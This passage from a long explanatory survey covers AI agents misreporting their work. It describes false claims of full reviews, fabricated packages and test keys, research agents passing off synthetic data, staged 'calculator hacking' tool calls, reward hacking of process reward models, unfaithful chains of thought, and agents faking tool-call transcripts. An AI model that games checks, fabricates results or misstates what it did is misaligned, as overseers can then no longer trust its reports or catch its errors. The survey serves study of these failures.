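| GLM-5.3-Flash | 100 | 40 | 20 | 5 | 35 | 67% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 100 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 | 75% |
| Grok-4.6 | 100 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 | 76% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 100 | 43 | 10 | 5 | 42 | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100 | 25 | 13 | 14 | 48 | 83% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 0 | 6 | 12 | 22 | 85% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 100 | 33 | 10 | 15 | 42 | 85% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 100 | 18 | 8 | 46 | 28 | 90% |
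| GPT-5.6-sol | 100 | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 | 95% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 100 | 22 | 3 | 31 | 44 | 96% |

In one run of the proof task, Claude Sonnet 5 opened a single proof but told the user it had read all 240 in full, along with two files of notes. It found none of the three faulty proofs the researchers had planted. In another run, Claude Opus 5 read 74 proofs line by line and told the user so. It described the 113 unread proofs in one folder as "the main gap in what I'm telling you", and it found two of the three faulty proofs.

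Silence about a gap is harder to judge than a false claim. During the release task, GPT-5.6-terra truthfully reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", but it had opened only 136 of them. Compiling a file checks that the code is well formed but doesn't show the model its contents, so a reader could easily think the model had reviewed more than it had. Someone who asks for a one-page brief may also be content with a targeted search. For measuring forgery, then, the 52.8% of incomplete runs that explicitly claimed a full review is a safer figure than the 80.4% that misled users. The choice matters most for Grok-4.6, which misled users in 76% of its incomplete runs but made an explicit false claim in only 10%.

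The false claims concealed missed defects. Each task contained one to four planted defects. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of them, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed more, 76.8%, but they had warned their users. Most of the harm came from skipping the reading. Agents reported 83.2% of the defects whose evidence they had fully read and 1.8% of the rest.

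Smyth and colleagues then ran six of the models another 1,200 times, requiring subagents in half of the runs and forbidding them in the other half. With subagents, the number of incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195 out of 600. The share of incomplete reviews that were misleading rose from 80.7% to 93.8%, but the total number of misleading reports fell from about 276 to 183 because so many more agents finished the review. The cost model predicts roughly this result when honest work gets easier, although the agents may also have inferred from the order to delegate that the user wanted a thorough review.

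The counts are reliable for these tasks. When Smyth and colleagues had the same judge reconsider each incomplete run eight times, all eight verdicts agreed in 91.1% of cases. But the rates don't apply to agents' work in general. The team designed large, scattered collections of files partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behavior, and they developed the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus.

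An agent can also make a false report about work that turns out well. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) confirmed false completion claims ranging from 17 for Opus to 55 for Sonnet, including some in runs that fully passed. About half of Sonnet's false claims had no concrete defect behind them. Typically, the agent said that all checks had passed when its own numbers were already below the required level.

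### Derivations built backwards

A derivation is also a record, since it tells the reader how someone got from the question to the answer. An agent that already knows part of the answer can construct a derivation that leads there. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026), an audit by the data company Scale AI of runs that had earned full marks, describes one such case.

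The agent had to work out an answer after viewing an image, and the user had disclosed the answer's first six characters. The agent computed its answer with a hash function, which turns any input into a random-looking string. It added a constant it had made up to the input, and the result began with the six disclosed characters. If those characters were hexadecimal digits, as is usual for hashes, a random constant would produce a match about once in 16.8 million tries. A match that rare is very unlikely to be luck, but a computer can easily find one by trying many constants. The calculation was real and anyone could repeat it, but it only appeared to derive the answer from the image, because the agent had chosen the input to produce the disclosed characters.

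The auditors judged this a deliberate violation. The constant had no justification, and its only notable property was that it reproduced the clue.

Luo, Luu and colleagues were more cautious about an agent that had to find facts in a web article about works of art. When the agent fetched the page, it received only an opening fragment, with none of the list entries it needed. It still gave a work's exact position on the list, said that the article stated this directly, and added a gallery number that was not in the text it had received. It also claimed to have verified everything. The agent did not earn its pass, and it probably invented the details. But the researchers found no sign that it was aiming at a weakness in the grading, so they did not count this as reward hacking.

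These cases differ in how much one can infer from the artifact about its origin. A constant that happens to hit a six-character target is very hard to explain innocently, but a confident sentence about an unread page could come from an agent that set out to deceive or from one that filled a gap with something plausible and did not check it.

### Stand-ins for missing software and data

An agent can forge something that the evaluator's check relies on, rather than falsify its report. Developers normally take passing tests as good evidence that a program has the software it needs. For *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents*, Matter (2026) built small projects that required a package the agents had no legitimate way to get. One package, for example, was on a server that could be reached only from a company's own network. The tests could pass only if the agent wrote a substitute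 for the package or altered the tests.

Under the basic instructions, Qwen3.5-Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna each made 16 attempts at two such projects. The tests passed in all 32.

In an earlier trial with a real project, Matter added a test that compared a digital signature with a value derived from a secret key, but left out the key. The agent looked for the key and tried to guess it. It then invented a key, wrote a package that supplied it, and changed the signature that the test expected to match. The test passed, but it only checked the agent's invented key against the agent's own signature.

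In further trials with SetupX, an existing setup agent, Matter added a rule to the prompt explicitly forbidding substitutes. Agents still fabricated the package in 15 of 24 runs, compared with 16 of 16 without the rule. Some cited the rule in their written reasoning shortly before breaking it. One described its fake package as "the expected environment setup, not a test workaround".

Matter's own, simpler agent responded better, but it stopped fabricating only when Matter combined several changes. A tool for reporting problems had no effect by itself. Neither did a general policy against reward hacking, or asking the agent to report whether the tests passed instead of making them pass. A direct rule against substitutes cut Qwen's fabrications to 3 of 16, but in the other 13 runs it kept working until it ran out of steps. When Matter combined the direct rule with the reporting tool and ended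 the run as soon as the agent used the tool, neither model fabricated anything in 16 runs. The result suggests that these agents could recognize a substitute as forbidden, but needed an acceptable way to stop without completing the task.

Not all of these runs were necessarily forgeries, because Matter graded almost entirely by whether the tests passed at the end, and an agent that openly told the user about its substitute would still count as having fabricated. Programmers often write such stand-ins for legitimate reasons. A stand-in becomes misleading when somebody treats the passing tests as proof of a working installation. The two existing harnesses that Matter studied mostly marked such runs as successful on that basis.

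According to NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers*, the computer scientist Nihar Shah told a conference on research integrity that two AI research agents had fabricated results when experiments did not go as expected. In the underlying paper, *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, which plan experiments, run them and write papers about them.

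The AI Scientist v2 and Agent Laboratory had to train a program to classify strings of colored shapes according to a hidden rule. To catch systems that peek at the test answers, the researchers had secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels, so an honest test accuracy could barely exceed 80% or 70%. The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% in three of its 20 runs and 97.48% in another. In five of the 20 runs, it had used only part of the supplied data or generated its own, and its papers sometimes failed to disclose this. Agent Laboratory did the same in two of its 20 runs, and neither paper mentioned it. The logs for one of those two runs show that it used made-up data to prototype faster. Neither system had peeked at the test answers.

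The experiments took place and produced the numbers, but the papers misrepresented which data the systems had used. "Fabricated" is a fair word for a synthetic dataset passed off as the real one, but readers could take it to mean that the systems typed in results without running anything, which the paper does not report.

Both systems also tended to select experiments by their test scores. When the researchers swapped the scores so that the candidate with the worst training and validation results had the best test result, The AI Scientist v2 selected it in 49% of trials, up from 0%, and Agent Laboratory selected it in 10%, up from 1%. A paper produced this way can report a true number while leaving out the failed attempts that make it unimpressive. A language model that looked for four kinds of flaw in the finished papers was right 51% of the time, about the same as chance.

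These systems ran on models that are now old. *Into the Unknown* (2026) gave nine newer agents fifteen open research problems each. Its judge found false claims of completed work in 68 of the 135 submissions. Six of the agents made such claims in 9 to 12 of their 15 papers, but GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 4, Claude Opus 5.5 in 2 and GPT-6 Astra in 1. That looks like real progress, but GPT-6 Astra was also the judge, so it graded its own papers.

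Agents can also fake other people's support for their work. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes a July 2026 cyber test at the institute in which an agent created fake online identities and used them to press a software project's maintainer to approve malicious code.

### Carelessness, imitation and reward

An agent can make a false report without lying. *DecepEval* (2026), a test for deception in agents, counts a false claim as deceptive only if the agent's recorded steps show that it was aware of a failure, or of a check it had not done, and then claimed the opposite. OverclaimBench does not infer whether the agent was aware, but it does establish that evidence against the claim was available to the agent, because the agent's own tool calls showed which files it had opened.

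Carelessness explains some of the cases well. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) hand-labeled 256 numerical claims in the submissions from *Into the Unknown*. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. The rest were missing from the files, so the agent may have invented them or may have computed them without saving them. The judge's checks for blatant cheating, such as hard-coded results, almost never found anything. Alfaqeeh and colleagues also had Claude Opus 5.5 grade 30 of the papers. It ranked the groups of developers in the same order as GPT-6 Astra had but passed twice as many papers, so the pass rates depend heavily on the judge.

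Smyth and colleagues noticed a related error when they gave a model a single faulty proof and asked it to sign off. Some runs restated the faulty step in its correct, familiar form and approved the proof. These runs also said that every step had a justification, although the faulty step was the only one without any. The model may have recognized a standard argument and described it without checking the one in the file. If so, its claim to have checked line by line was false, but it need not have planned to deceive.

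If carelessness alone caused false records, agents should sometimes understate their work. OverclaimBench can't show whether this happens, because it labeled every complete run automatically and never examined what those agents said about their coverage. Carelessness is a poor explanation when an agent quotes a rule against fake packages and then writes a fake package.

An agent can also talk itself into a false claim, which falls between error and lying. *Trilemma* (2026) placed agents in situations where honesty, confidentiality and finishing the task conflicted. Among 41 open-weight agents that made false claims, only eight invented something. Most started from something true, often real earlier work, and drew a conclusion that contradicted other evidence they had. In 20 cases the agent acknowledged the problem in its written reasoning. In 18 of those it argued the doubt away, and in 12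 it ended up treating the false claim as true. The agent that redefined its fake package as ordinary setup did something similar.

Imitation could produce false reports with even less thought. In the text that language models learn from, reports on reviews usually follow actual reviews and sound thorough. A model could copy the form of these reports without basing each statement on what it did. In OverclaimBench, agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it, which fits this explanation well. But none of these studies tested the explanation directly, and the same result would follow if training had rewarded confident reports regardless of the work.

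Reward could also be the cause. A grader that reads only the final report may give an honest admission a lower mark than a false claim of completion, which would produce the deceptive inflation that Lang and colleagues predicted. Some direct evidence comes from OpenAI, which attributed false claims by its o3 model to graders that had rewarded successful-looking attempts. Smyth and colleagues recount that OpenAI responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding the model for admitting failure. Yet the later GPT-5.6 models still misled users in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. The remedy may have been too narrow, or bad grading may have been only part of the cause.

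Smyth and colleagues also suggest a version in which the graders made no mistakes. If the training tasks were easy enough, agents would always have done the work they reported. The goal of doing the work and the goal of claiming to have done it would then have fit the training equally well, and would lead to different behavior only later, on a more tedious job.

These explanations are compatible, and the evidence doesn't show how much each contributes. OpenAI's account of o3 is especially informative because OpenAI could inspect the training. For most of the other models, outsiders can only infer a cause from behavior.

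The studies also leave open whether rewarding the right history makes forgery more common. The researchers tested finished models, most of which were not known to have been trained on a process reward. The false reports show that agents misstate what they did even without a known reward for the steps. The closest thing to a test of agents that expected their steps to be checked was an unplanned incident in 2026, when OpenAI agents that were supposed to be running in isolation broke into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face while trying to game an evaluation. According to METR's investigation, as summarized by Smyth and colleagues, agents that expected the scorer to inspect their transcripts tried out ways of tampering with them. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls, the part of the record that OverclaimBench relies on to catch false reports.

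## Real steps taken only to satisfy the check

A log that an agent can't edit would expose a faked tool call, but not a real one made for show. OpenAI's GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, could search the web through a browser tool. It sometimes used the browser to do a sum and then behaved as though it had looked something up. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues call this *calculator hacking* in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. The log accurately recorded a real tool call, but the answer seemed to rest on a search the model hadn't made.

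This is staging, like the tutor's dictated proof, though not quite a pure case, because the sum may have helped with the answer. It still did nothing that a search is meant to do.

OpenAI reportedly traced the behavior to a training bug that rewarded superficial use of web tools. If so, the model could earn the same reward with less effort by doing a sum instead of a search. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) appears to list the same behavior under the name "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations". That name suggests the model may also have benefited from not having to cite a source, since a calculation doesn't need one.

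OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that calculator hacking was the most frequent of the misaligned behaviors it examined in GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues tried to forecast how often later models would do it. They took real ChatGPT conversations, removed the last response and had the new model write another. A grader model then read the new response and the reasoning behind it, and labeled any misbehavior. For GPT-5.4, they predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, a large fall from GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0. After the release they observed 35.2, about three times the GPT-5.2 rate.

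This was their largest error across 20 kinds of misbehavior. Williams and colleagues blame it mainly on differences between their simulation and the live product. That is plausible for behavior that depends on a tool, and it means a test with imperfect copies of the tools can miss staging almost entirely. The same graders found that GPT-5.4 misstated or invented tool results in 206.8 of every 100,000 responses, about six times the rate of calculator hacking. Forging therefore looks more common than this kind of staging in ordinary chats, although the graders would have missed staged searches that left no sign in the response or the reasoning.

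### What a complete log leaves out

A log lists the steps an agent took in order, but not what would have happened without them, so it doesn't show whether a given step affected the outcome. For example, two agents can make identical tool calls to open the same 240 files and receive the same text. One might use all of it, while the other writes its brief from the first ten files.

Smyth and colleagues' one-line standard for counting a file as opened was reasonable for agents that had no reason to try to meet it. If used in training, it would reward an agent for printing one distinctive line from every file, which a short script can do.

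Better logs can make staging more attractive than forgery. Under the school's original rules, forging the drafts yields the tutor 9 − 10p on average, where p is the chance that the school catches it. Suppose that dictating the proof reduces the tutor's net reward by 2, because the student has to sit and type it. If the school checks only whether anyone has altered the record, dictation always passes and yields 8, compared with 4 for honest teaching. Dictating therefore yields more than forging once the school catches more than 10% of forgeries.

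The content of a log can still reveal staging. In a calculator-hacking case, for example, anyone who reads the query can see that it is a sum. Staging is hardest to spot when the step looks exactly like useful work. An evaluator then has to test what the step contributed.

One test is to delete the step and see whether the result changes. It works well on the cases in *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026), which describes training GPT-5 to write kernels, small programs that run on a graphics processor. The model was supposed to replace standard operations with custom kernels. The researchers found six kinds of hack. In the crudest, the program only called the standard operation. In another, the standard operation computed the result and a custom kernel then copied it unchanged. In a third, custom kernels added zero to some numbers and multiplied others by one.

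These kernels ran, so they would have passed a check for custom kernels in the code or in a log of what the processor executed. But an evaluator could delete them and get the same output.

Deletion is a poor test of checking, however, because even a careful reader leaves a proof unchanged after finding no mistake. A better test is to plant a mistake and see whether the reader finds it, as Smyth and colleagues did with their faulty proofs. Both tests require the evaluator to rerun part of the task under different conditions, which takes more work than reading a log. Researchers face the same problem with a model's written reasoning, which may not have produced the answer that follows it.

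### When every step earns a reward

Process reward models encourage staging more directly when developers train a model against them, which Lightman and colleagues did not do. In reinforcement learning, the model typically writes several solutions to the same problem, and the reward model scores them. Training then makes the above-average solutions more likely and the below-average ones less likely. If some solutions happen to score well because of how they are divided into steps, training reinforces that way of dividing them.

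The simplest way to turn step scores into a reward is to take the share of steps that the grader marks correct. A solution with three good steps and one bad step scores 3/4, or 0.75. If the model splits each good step into four smaller ones, the solution has twelve good steps and one bad one, and it scores 12/13, or 0.92. More generally, splitting each of g good steps into m parts, with b bad steps left alone, gives

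gm / (gm + b),

which approaches 1 as m grows. The mistake is still there. The model can also put the whole solution into a single step. If the grader judges that step correct, the score is 1.

Both things happened to Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, who trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open-weight model specialized in mathematics. Their grader wrote a short assessment of each step, marked the step correct or incorrect, and ended with an overall verdict. In one version of the reward, 60% depended on the verdict and 40% on the share of correct steps:

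r = 0.4 · k/n + 0.6 · y

Here k of the n steps are correct, and y is 1 if the grader accepts the solution and 0 if it doesn't. If the grader rejects the four-step solution above, splitting its good steps raises the reward only from 0.30 to 0.37.

Even that small gain can have a large effect on training, because the training method divides each solution's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation. If the padded half of a group scores 0.37 and the other half 0.30, the padded solutions get a signal of +1 and the rest get −1. They would get the same signals if the scores were 1 and 0. On problems that the model always gets wrong, a small reward for padding can therefore supply the whole training signal.

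The solutions grew longer as training went on. Rahman and colleagues show an earlier 19-step solution and a later 39-step solution to the same problem about number bases, both with the correct answer of 70. The later solution has separate steps stating that 17 is in base b, that 97 is too, and that both need converting. It also mistakenly lists 14 among the divisors greater than 16 before discarding it. If the grader marked that slip as an error, it would lower the step score by 1/39, whereas a slip in the shorter solution would lower it by 1/19. Padding doesn't raise the score of a solution without errors, but the model doesn't reliably identify which of its solutions have none.

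Rahman and colleagues also tried a more selective reward, which reinforced only the correct steps of accepted solutions and discouraged only the incorrect steps of rejected ones. Without further penalties, padding became even worse. The grader had trouble with long solutions and marked few of their steps incorrect, so the reward had little basis for treating steps differently.

A third reward led the model to merge its steps. The reward gave each correct step 1/K and each incorrect step −1/K, where K is the number of steps in the solution, and then compared steps across the whole group. A correct step in a 20-step solution earns 0.05, while a correct one-step solution earns 1. If the average step in the group earns 0.2, every correct step in the long solution scores below average. The model learned to put everything inside one pair of step markers. The grader still tried to read the contents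 as several steps, but it usually marked the first one correct, which was enough to earn the reward.

Rahman and colleagues connect the padding and the merging to the lack of *step penalties*. How much a penalty helps depends on its form. The reward of −1/K already penalizes bad steps, but the penalty shrinks as the solution gets longer. The four-step solution scores (3 − 1)/4 = 0.5, and the padded one scores (12 − 1)/13 ≈ 0.85. If each bad step instead subtracts a fixed amount and good steps add nothing, both solutions score the same, so padding doesn't help. A penalty on every step also discourages padding, but it gives the model another reason to merge steps.

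In the most damaging exploit, the model attempted the assigned problem, then added an unrelated problem that it could solve and worked through that correctly. One question asked how many minutes a woman's walk would take, and the right answer was 204. The model answered 2.5, a speed it had found along the way, then multiplied a small matrix by −½. The grader gave the response full marks. With both versions of the step grader, training rewards reached the maximum within 50 to 100 training steps, while accuracy on the test problems fell to nearly zero.

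Format rules stopped this by giving a solution no reward unless it contained exactly one final answer with no text after it. A grader that judged only the final answer collapsed in the same way after about 400 training steps, so the weakness wasn't limited to process rewards. In both cases, the grader was a learned model that could mistake one problem for another.

With those rules in place, Rahman and colleagues used reinforcement learning with their grader to raise average accuracy on six sets of mathematics problems from 34.5% to 47.4%. Using a program that compared each final answer with the known correct one raised it to 43.9%. They had also trained the grader without giving it any correct answers. Checking the process worked here, but the more successful reward used only the grader's overall verdict on the steps, so the model earned nothing extra for writing more steps.

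The selective reward scored 44.0% on the three sets where the team compared their designs, compared with 41.1% for the verdict alone and 38% for the answer check. Rewarding individual steps can therefore help, but the reward that mixed in the share of correct steps did worst of the four.

### Scoring a solution by its worst step

Summing step scores is even easier to exploit than averaging them, because every extra step with a positive score adds to the total. Reinforcement learning normally uses a sum, crediting each step with its own reward and all the rewards after it. In *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025), this caused a collapse after 25 training steps. By training step 80, the model averaged around 30% on five sets of mathematics problems, down from 39.5% before training.

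Cheng and colleagues traced the failure through one solution from training. Its first three steps described a plan and got high scores, while the next six carried out the plan and contained mistakes. Summing the step scores made the planning steps much more likely and the later steps less likely, so the model learned to plan without solving anything. The grader had some reason to score planning highly, since good planning is useful, but the plans no longer led to a solution.

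Their remedy, PURE, scores a solution by its worst step. If r₁, …, rₙ are the step scores and step w has the lowest, each step up to and including w is credited with min(r₁, …, rₙ), and each later step gets 0. Adding a step can't raise the minimum, so padding no longer improves a solution's score. The table applies this to the earlier example, with a score of 1 for a good step and 0 for a bad one.

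| Version of the solution | Steps | Sum | Average | Worst step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three good steps and one bad | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Each good step split into four | 13 | 12 | 0.92 | 0 |
| Everything merged into one step, judged correct | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The bad step left out | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

A model can't improve its worst step by adding others, but the last two rows show that it can still hide that step inside a larger one or omit it. Multiplying the steps' chances of being correct, as Lightman and colleagues did, has similar effects. At 98% per step, three steps score 0.94 and twelve score 0.78, so padding lowers the score and merging steps raises it.

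Worst-step scoring kept training stable for more than 200 steps. Cheng and colleagues did see solutions shrink to a single very long step, but this came from the baseline they compared solutions with, which penalized solutions more heavily the more steps they had. They fixed it by calculating the baseline per token instead of per step.

The other failure was harder to remove. At around step 270, the process score rose while the share of correct answers fell sharply. The model had started to reply "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or to return nothing at all. The grader read each solution in order and scored each step without access to the steps after it. A polite phrase contains no mathematical error, so it could score well as a harmless opening, and the grader could not lower that score when no solution followed. This happened in every experiment that relied on process rewards alone, and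 Cheng and colleagues considered it inevitable with that type of grader.

They avoided this by supplying known answers for around 800 of the about 8,000 training problems and adding a reward for matching them. This kept training stable and gave the best average result on each of the three models they tried.

But even an answer check can reward useless steps. In another run, Cheng and colleagues kept the known answers but doubled the weight of the process rewards. Around step 361 the model began to produce long, repetitive solutions that the answer check still accepted, and within five updates its accuracy collapsed. The team tried withholding reward from solutions that a program flagged as repetitive, but the model learned to repeat itself in ways the program didn't detect.

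### Comparing process scores only among correct answers

A stronger grader can also reward length. *PAPO* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to score each whole solution as fatally flawed (0), largely correct (0.5) or fully correct (1). In the standard setup, this judge also saw a reference solution. When the judge's score was the only reward, accuracy on a set of olympiad problems at first rose normally, to 44.0% by training step 300. Solutions then became much longer and earned higher scores while accuracy stagnated. After step 600, accuracy fell from 29.6% to 2.4% within 100 steps, as the reward reached its maximum. By the end, the model was writing memorized filler unrelated to the question.

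Tan and colleagues think the collapse reinforced itself. Once the judge gives a long, wrong solution a good score, that solution can beat the group average, and training produces more like it. Their remedy gives each solution two separate signals. The first compares the correctness of its final answer with that of the whole group. The second compares its score from the judge only with the scores of other solutions that have the right answer. A solution with a wrong answer gets 0 for the second signal, whatever the judge's score.

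A made-up group of four solutions shows the difference:

| Solution | Judge's score | Signal from the judge's score alone | Signal with separate comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, rigorous | 1 | +0.90 | +2 |
| Right answer, minor flaws | 0.5 | −0.30 | 0 |
| Wrong answer, padded | 1 | +0.90 | −1 |
| Wrong answer, short | 0 | −1.51 | −1 |

Training on the judge's score alone encourages the padded wrong answer and discourages a right one, while training with the separate comparisons discourages both wrong answers equally.

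Multiplying the judge's score by 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one also prevented the collapse, but accuracy then peaked at 46.7%, hardly better than the 46.3% that Tan and colleagues got from rewarding right answers alone. Separate comparisons reached 51.3%. They help because an answer check gives no training signal when every solution in a group is right or every one is wrong, while the judge's score can still distinguish a careful derivation from a lucky guess. With answer checking alone, the share of solutions without any training signal rose from about 40% to 69% during training.

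The three teams used different graders and test problems, so their figures are comparable only within a row.

| Study and starting model | Test | Answers only | Process only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 6 problem sets | 43.9% | 47.4% | – |
| Cheng and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 5 problem sets | 48.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |
| Cheng and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | 5 problem sets | 43.8% | 45.6% | 47.6% |
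| Cheng and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 5 problem sets | 40.6% | 40.3% | 43.3% |
| Tan and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | olympiad problems | 46.3% | 44.0%, later 2.4% | 51.3% |

Process rewards don't have to ruin training. Cheng and colleagues reached the same accuracy with them in about 30% as many training steps as with answer checking. But their figures come from the best saved version of each model, so the scores for process rewards alone leave out the later collapse into "Thank you." A developer would need some problems with known answers to know when to stop training.

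The 53.3% is also high largely because of one problem set, the high-school competition AMC23, where the combined reward scored 82.5% and the other two scored 60% each. Across the remaining four sets, the three rewards averaged between 45.3% and 46.0%. The advantage of combining the rewards is more convincing on the other two models, where it appears on most of the sets. Tan and colleagues found a similar advantage in 28 of 30 comparisons, across five models and six benchmarks.

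All of these experiments used tasks where the developers mainly wanted right answers and could check them. Padding and filler were easy to recognize as failures because accuracy fell. An answer check gives much less protection when the outcome is correct despite a staged step. The kernel that copied its input would have passed because it returned the correct output, and so would the tutor's dictated proof. The method of Tan and colleagues would then group this proof with those that students had worked out themselves, and the judge would compare them on how good the drafts looked, which a tutor that dictates can control.

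## Written reasoning as evidence of how an answer was reached

A reasoning model drafts a *chain of thought* before it answers a hard question, and this intermediate text feeds into the answer. Developers and automated monitors read it to find out how the model reached its answer.

A model could write the same chain of thought for an answer it reached in any of three ways. Suppose it answers 48 to a counting problem, and its chain of thought derives 48 correctly. The derivation may have produced the answer, in which case the model would have answered differently without it. The model may instead have settled on 48 immediately and then written a solution that didn't affect its answer. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) calls such text *performative*. A third possibility is that the model copied 48 from a leaked answer key and made up a derivation to fit.

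A chain of thought can even help produce an answer without describing how the model reached it. TecnoAndroid's *Intelligenza artificiale* describes a thought experiment by researchers at Bar-Ilan University in which someone solving a problem at a whiteboard loses all memory every ten seconds and can write only one word before each lapse. The words help the person solve the problem, but they don't record the thinking done between one word and the next.

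### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

One simple test is to give a model a hint and see whether its reasoning mentions it. Anthropic ran this test in April 2025 on its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and on the open-weight model DeepSeek R1. According to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), Claude mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had used it, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. When the researchers rewarded the models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints, the models often wrote false justifications for those answers.

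Leaving a hint out of written reasoning is weaker evidence of a cover story than inventing a reason. Exame also describes work by Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava, who found that a hint can shape the written steps even if the model never mentions it. For some models, other measures of faithfulness rated as faithful more than half of the explanations that had failed the hint test.

Models also contradict themselves when nobody has planted anything in the prompt. Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked models whether X is bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y is bigger than X. Some models systematically answered yes to both, or no to both, and gave a coherent argument each time. The researchers suspect that a bias towards yes or no determined the answer and the argument came afterwards. The rate of these contradictions was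 as high as 13% among production models, but only 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its thinking mode.

Anthropic researchers have also traced the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku on a problem too hard for it. As *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps* recounts, they gave the model a supposed solution and asked it to check the result. The model worked backwards from the supplied answer, but its chain of thought presented this as a justification. When it had no supplied answer, the model guessed, but its chain of thought falsely described using a calculator.

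### When the model settles on its answer

For ordinary questions without hints, researchers can ask how early in the reasoning the final answer was already fixed. In March 2026 Boppana and colleagues compared three ways to find out, using DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. At many points in each chain of thought, they tried to predict the model's final answer:

- from its *activations*, the numbers it computes internally, using a small trained classifier called a *probe*
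- by cutting the reasoning off and making the model answer at once
- from the text so far, by asking another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which answer the reasoning had reached, if any

If the probe or the forced answer matches the final answer well before the text reveals it, the text in between is performative by the paper's definition.

The study used two sets of multiple-choice questions: MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, and GPQA-Diamond, which contains graduate-level science questions. On MMLU, the probe and the forced answer were accurate from the beginning, and the text monitor caught up later. On GPQA, all three began with low accuracy and improved more gradually. The team then measured the difference between the probe's and the monitor's rates of improvement, where 0 means they improved at the same rate. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA. For GPT-OSS,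 it was 0.435 and 0.227, so even its reasoning on hard questions was partly performative.

One MMLU question was about what people meant by the term "New World Order". The probe's confidence in option B was above 90% before the reasoning began. DeepSeek-R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but the probe's confidence did not change. On a question about Python, however, the probe at first favored an answer that would have been right in Python 2. At step 38 the model wrote that the question was about Python 3, and both the text and the probe switched to the correct answer.

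If the later text adds nothing, stopping early should barely reduce accuracy. Boppana and colleagues stopped the reasoning once the probe was confident enough, and used the probe's answer. They report that this cut token use by up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA at similar accuracy. Their detailed results show a larger cut on GPQA, 40%, with 97% of the original accuracy kept.

They also asked whether phrases such as "wait, that's wrong" are part of the performance, and mostly concluded that they are not. In 215 of 522 MMLU responses, the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or above throughout. In those responses, 2.0% of steps contained backtracking, a sudden realization or a reconsideration, compared with 4.5% in the others. Changes of mind in the text are therefore more common in responses where the model's internal state is also unsettled. The paper's summary says they appear "almost exclusively"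 there, which is too strong if the confident responses still had them at nearly half the rate. The timing within a response was inconsistent. DeepSeek-R1's reconsiderations were twice as common shortly after a shift in the probe on MMLU, but not on GPQA, and for GPT-OSS the text seemed to change before the probe did.

*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) demonstrates another way probes can mislead. Just before Qwen3.5-4B first named a wrong candidate, one probe predicted that candidate from the model's activations with 96.6% accuracy. Another probe predicted the final answer from the same activations with 22.1% accuracy, close to chance. A probe that appears to detect a decision may therefore be detecting only the next word. But when Han and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on MMLU questions, in a setting more like that of *Reasoning Theater*, the final answer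 was much easier to predict than the next candidate.

This objection applies less to forced answers, because the model has to give an answer, whereas a probe may find one that the model would not yet give if asked. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) also draws this distinction.

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) made three open-weight models give an answer after every sentence of their reasoning. They kept only responses in which the reasoning had clearly helped. A single sentence usually accounted for most of the rise in confidence. For gpt-oss-20b, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The largest jump often came 13–23% of the way through the reasoning for Google's Gemma 4, and 43–68% of the way through for gpt-oss-20b. gpt-oss-20b kept its answer in 61% of runs when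 the researchers altered 20% of the numbers before the jump, and in 95% when they altered 20% of the numbers after it.

Much of the text after the jump consisted of doubts and rechecking, and it rarely changed the answer. This weakens the finding that such language reflects real uncertainty. But the model may have found no mistakes, so this doesn't prove the rechecking was for show.

Some models do need their full written reasoning to reach an answer. In a similar truncation test in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026), nearly all the models became more likely to give their final answer as the reasoning approached its end.

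### What single steps contribute

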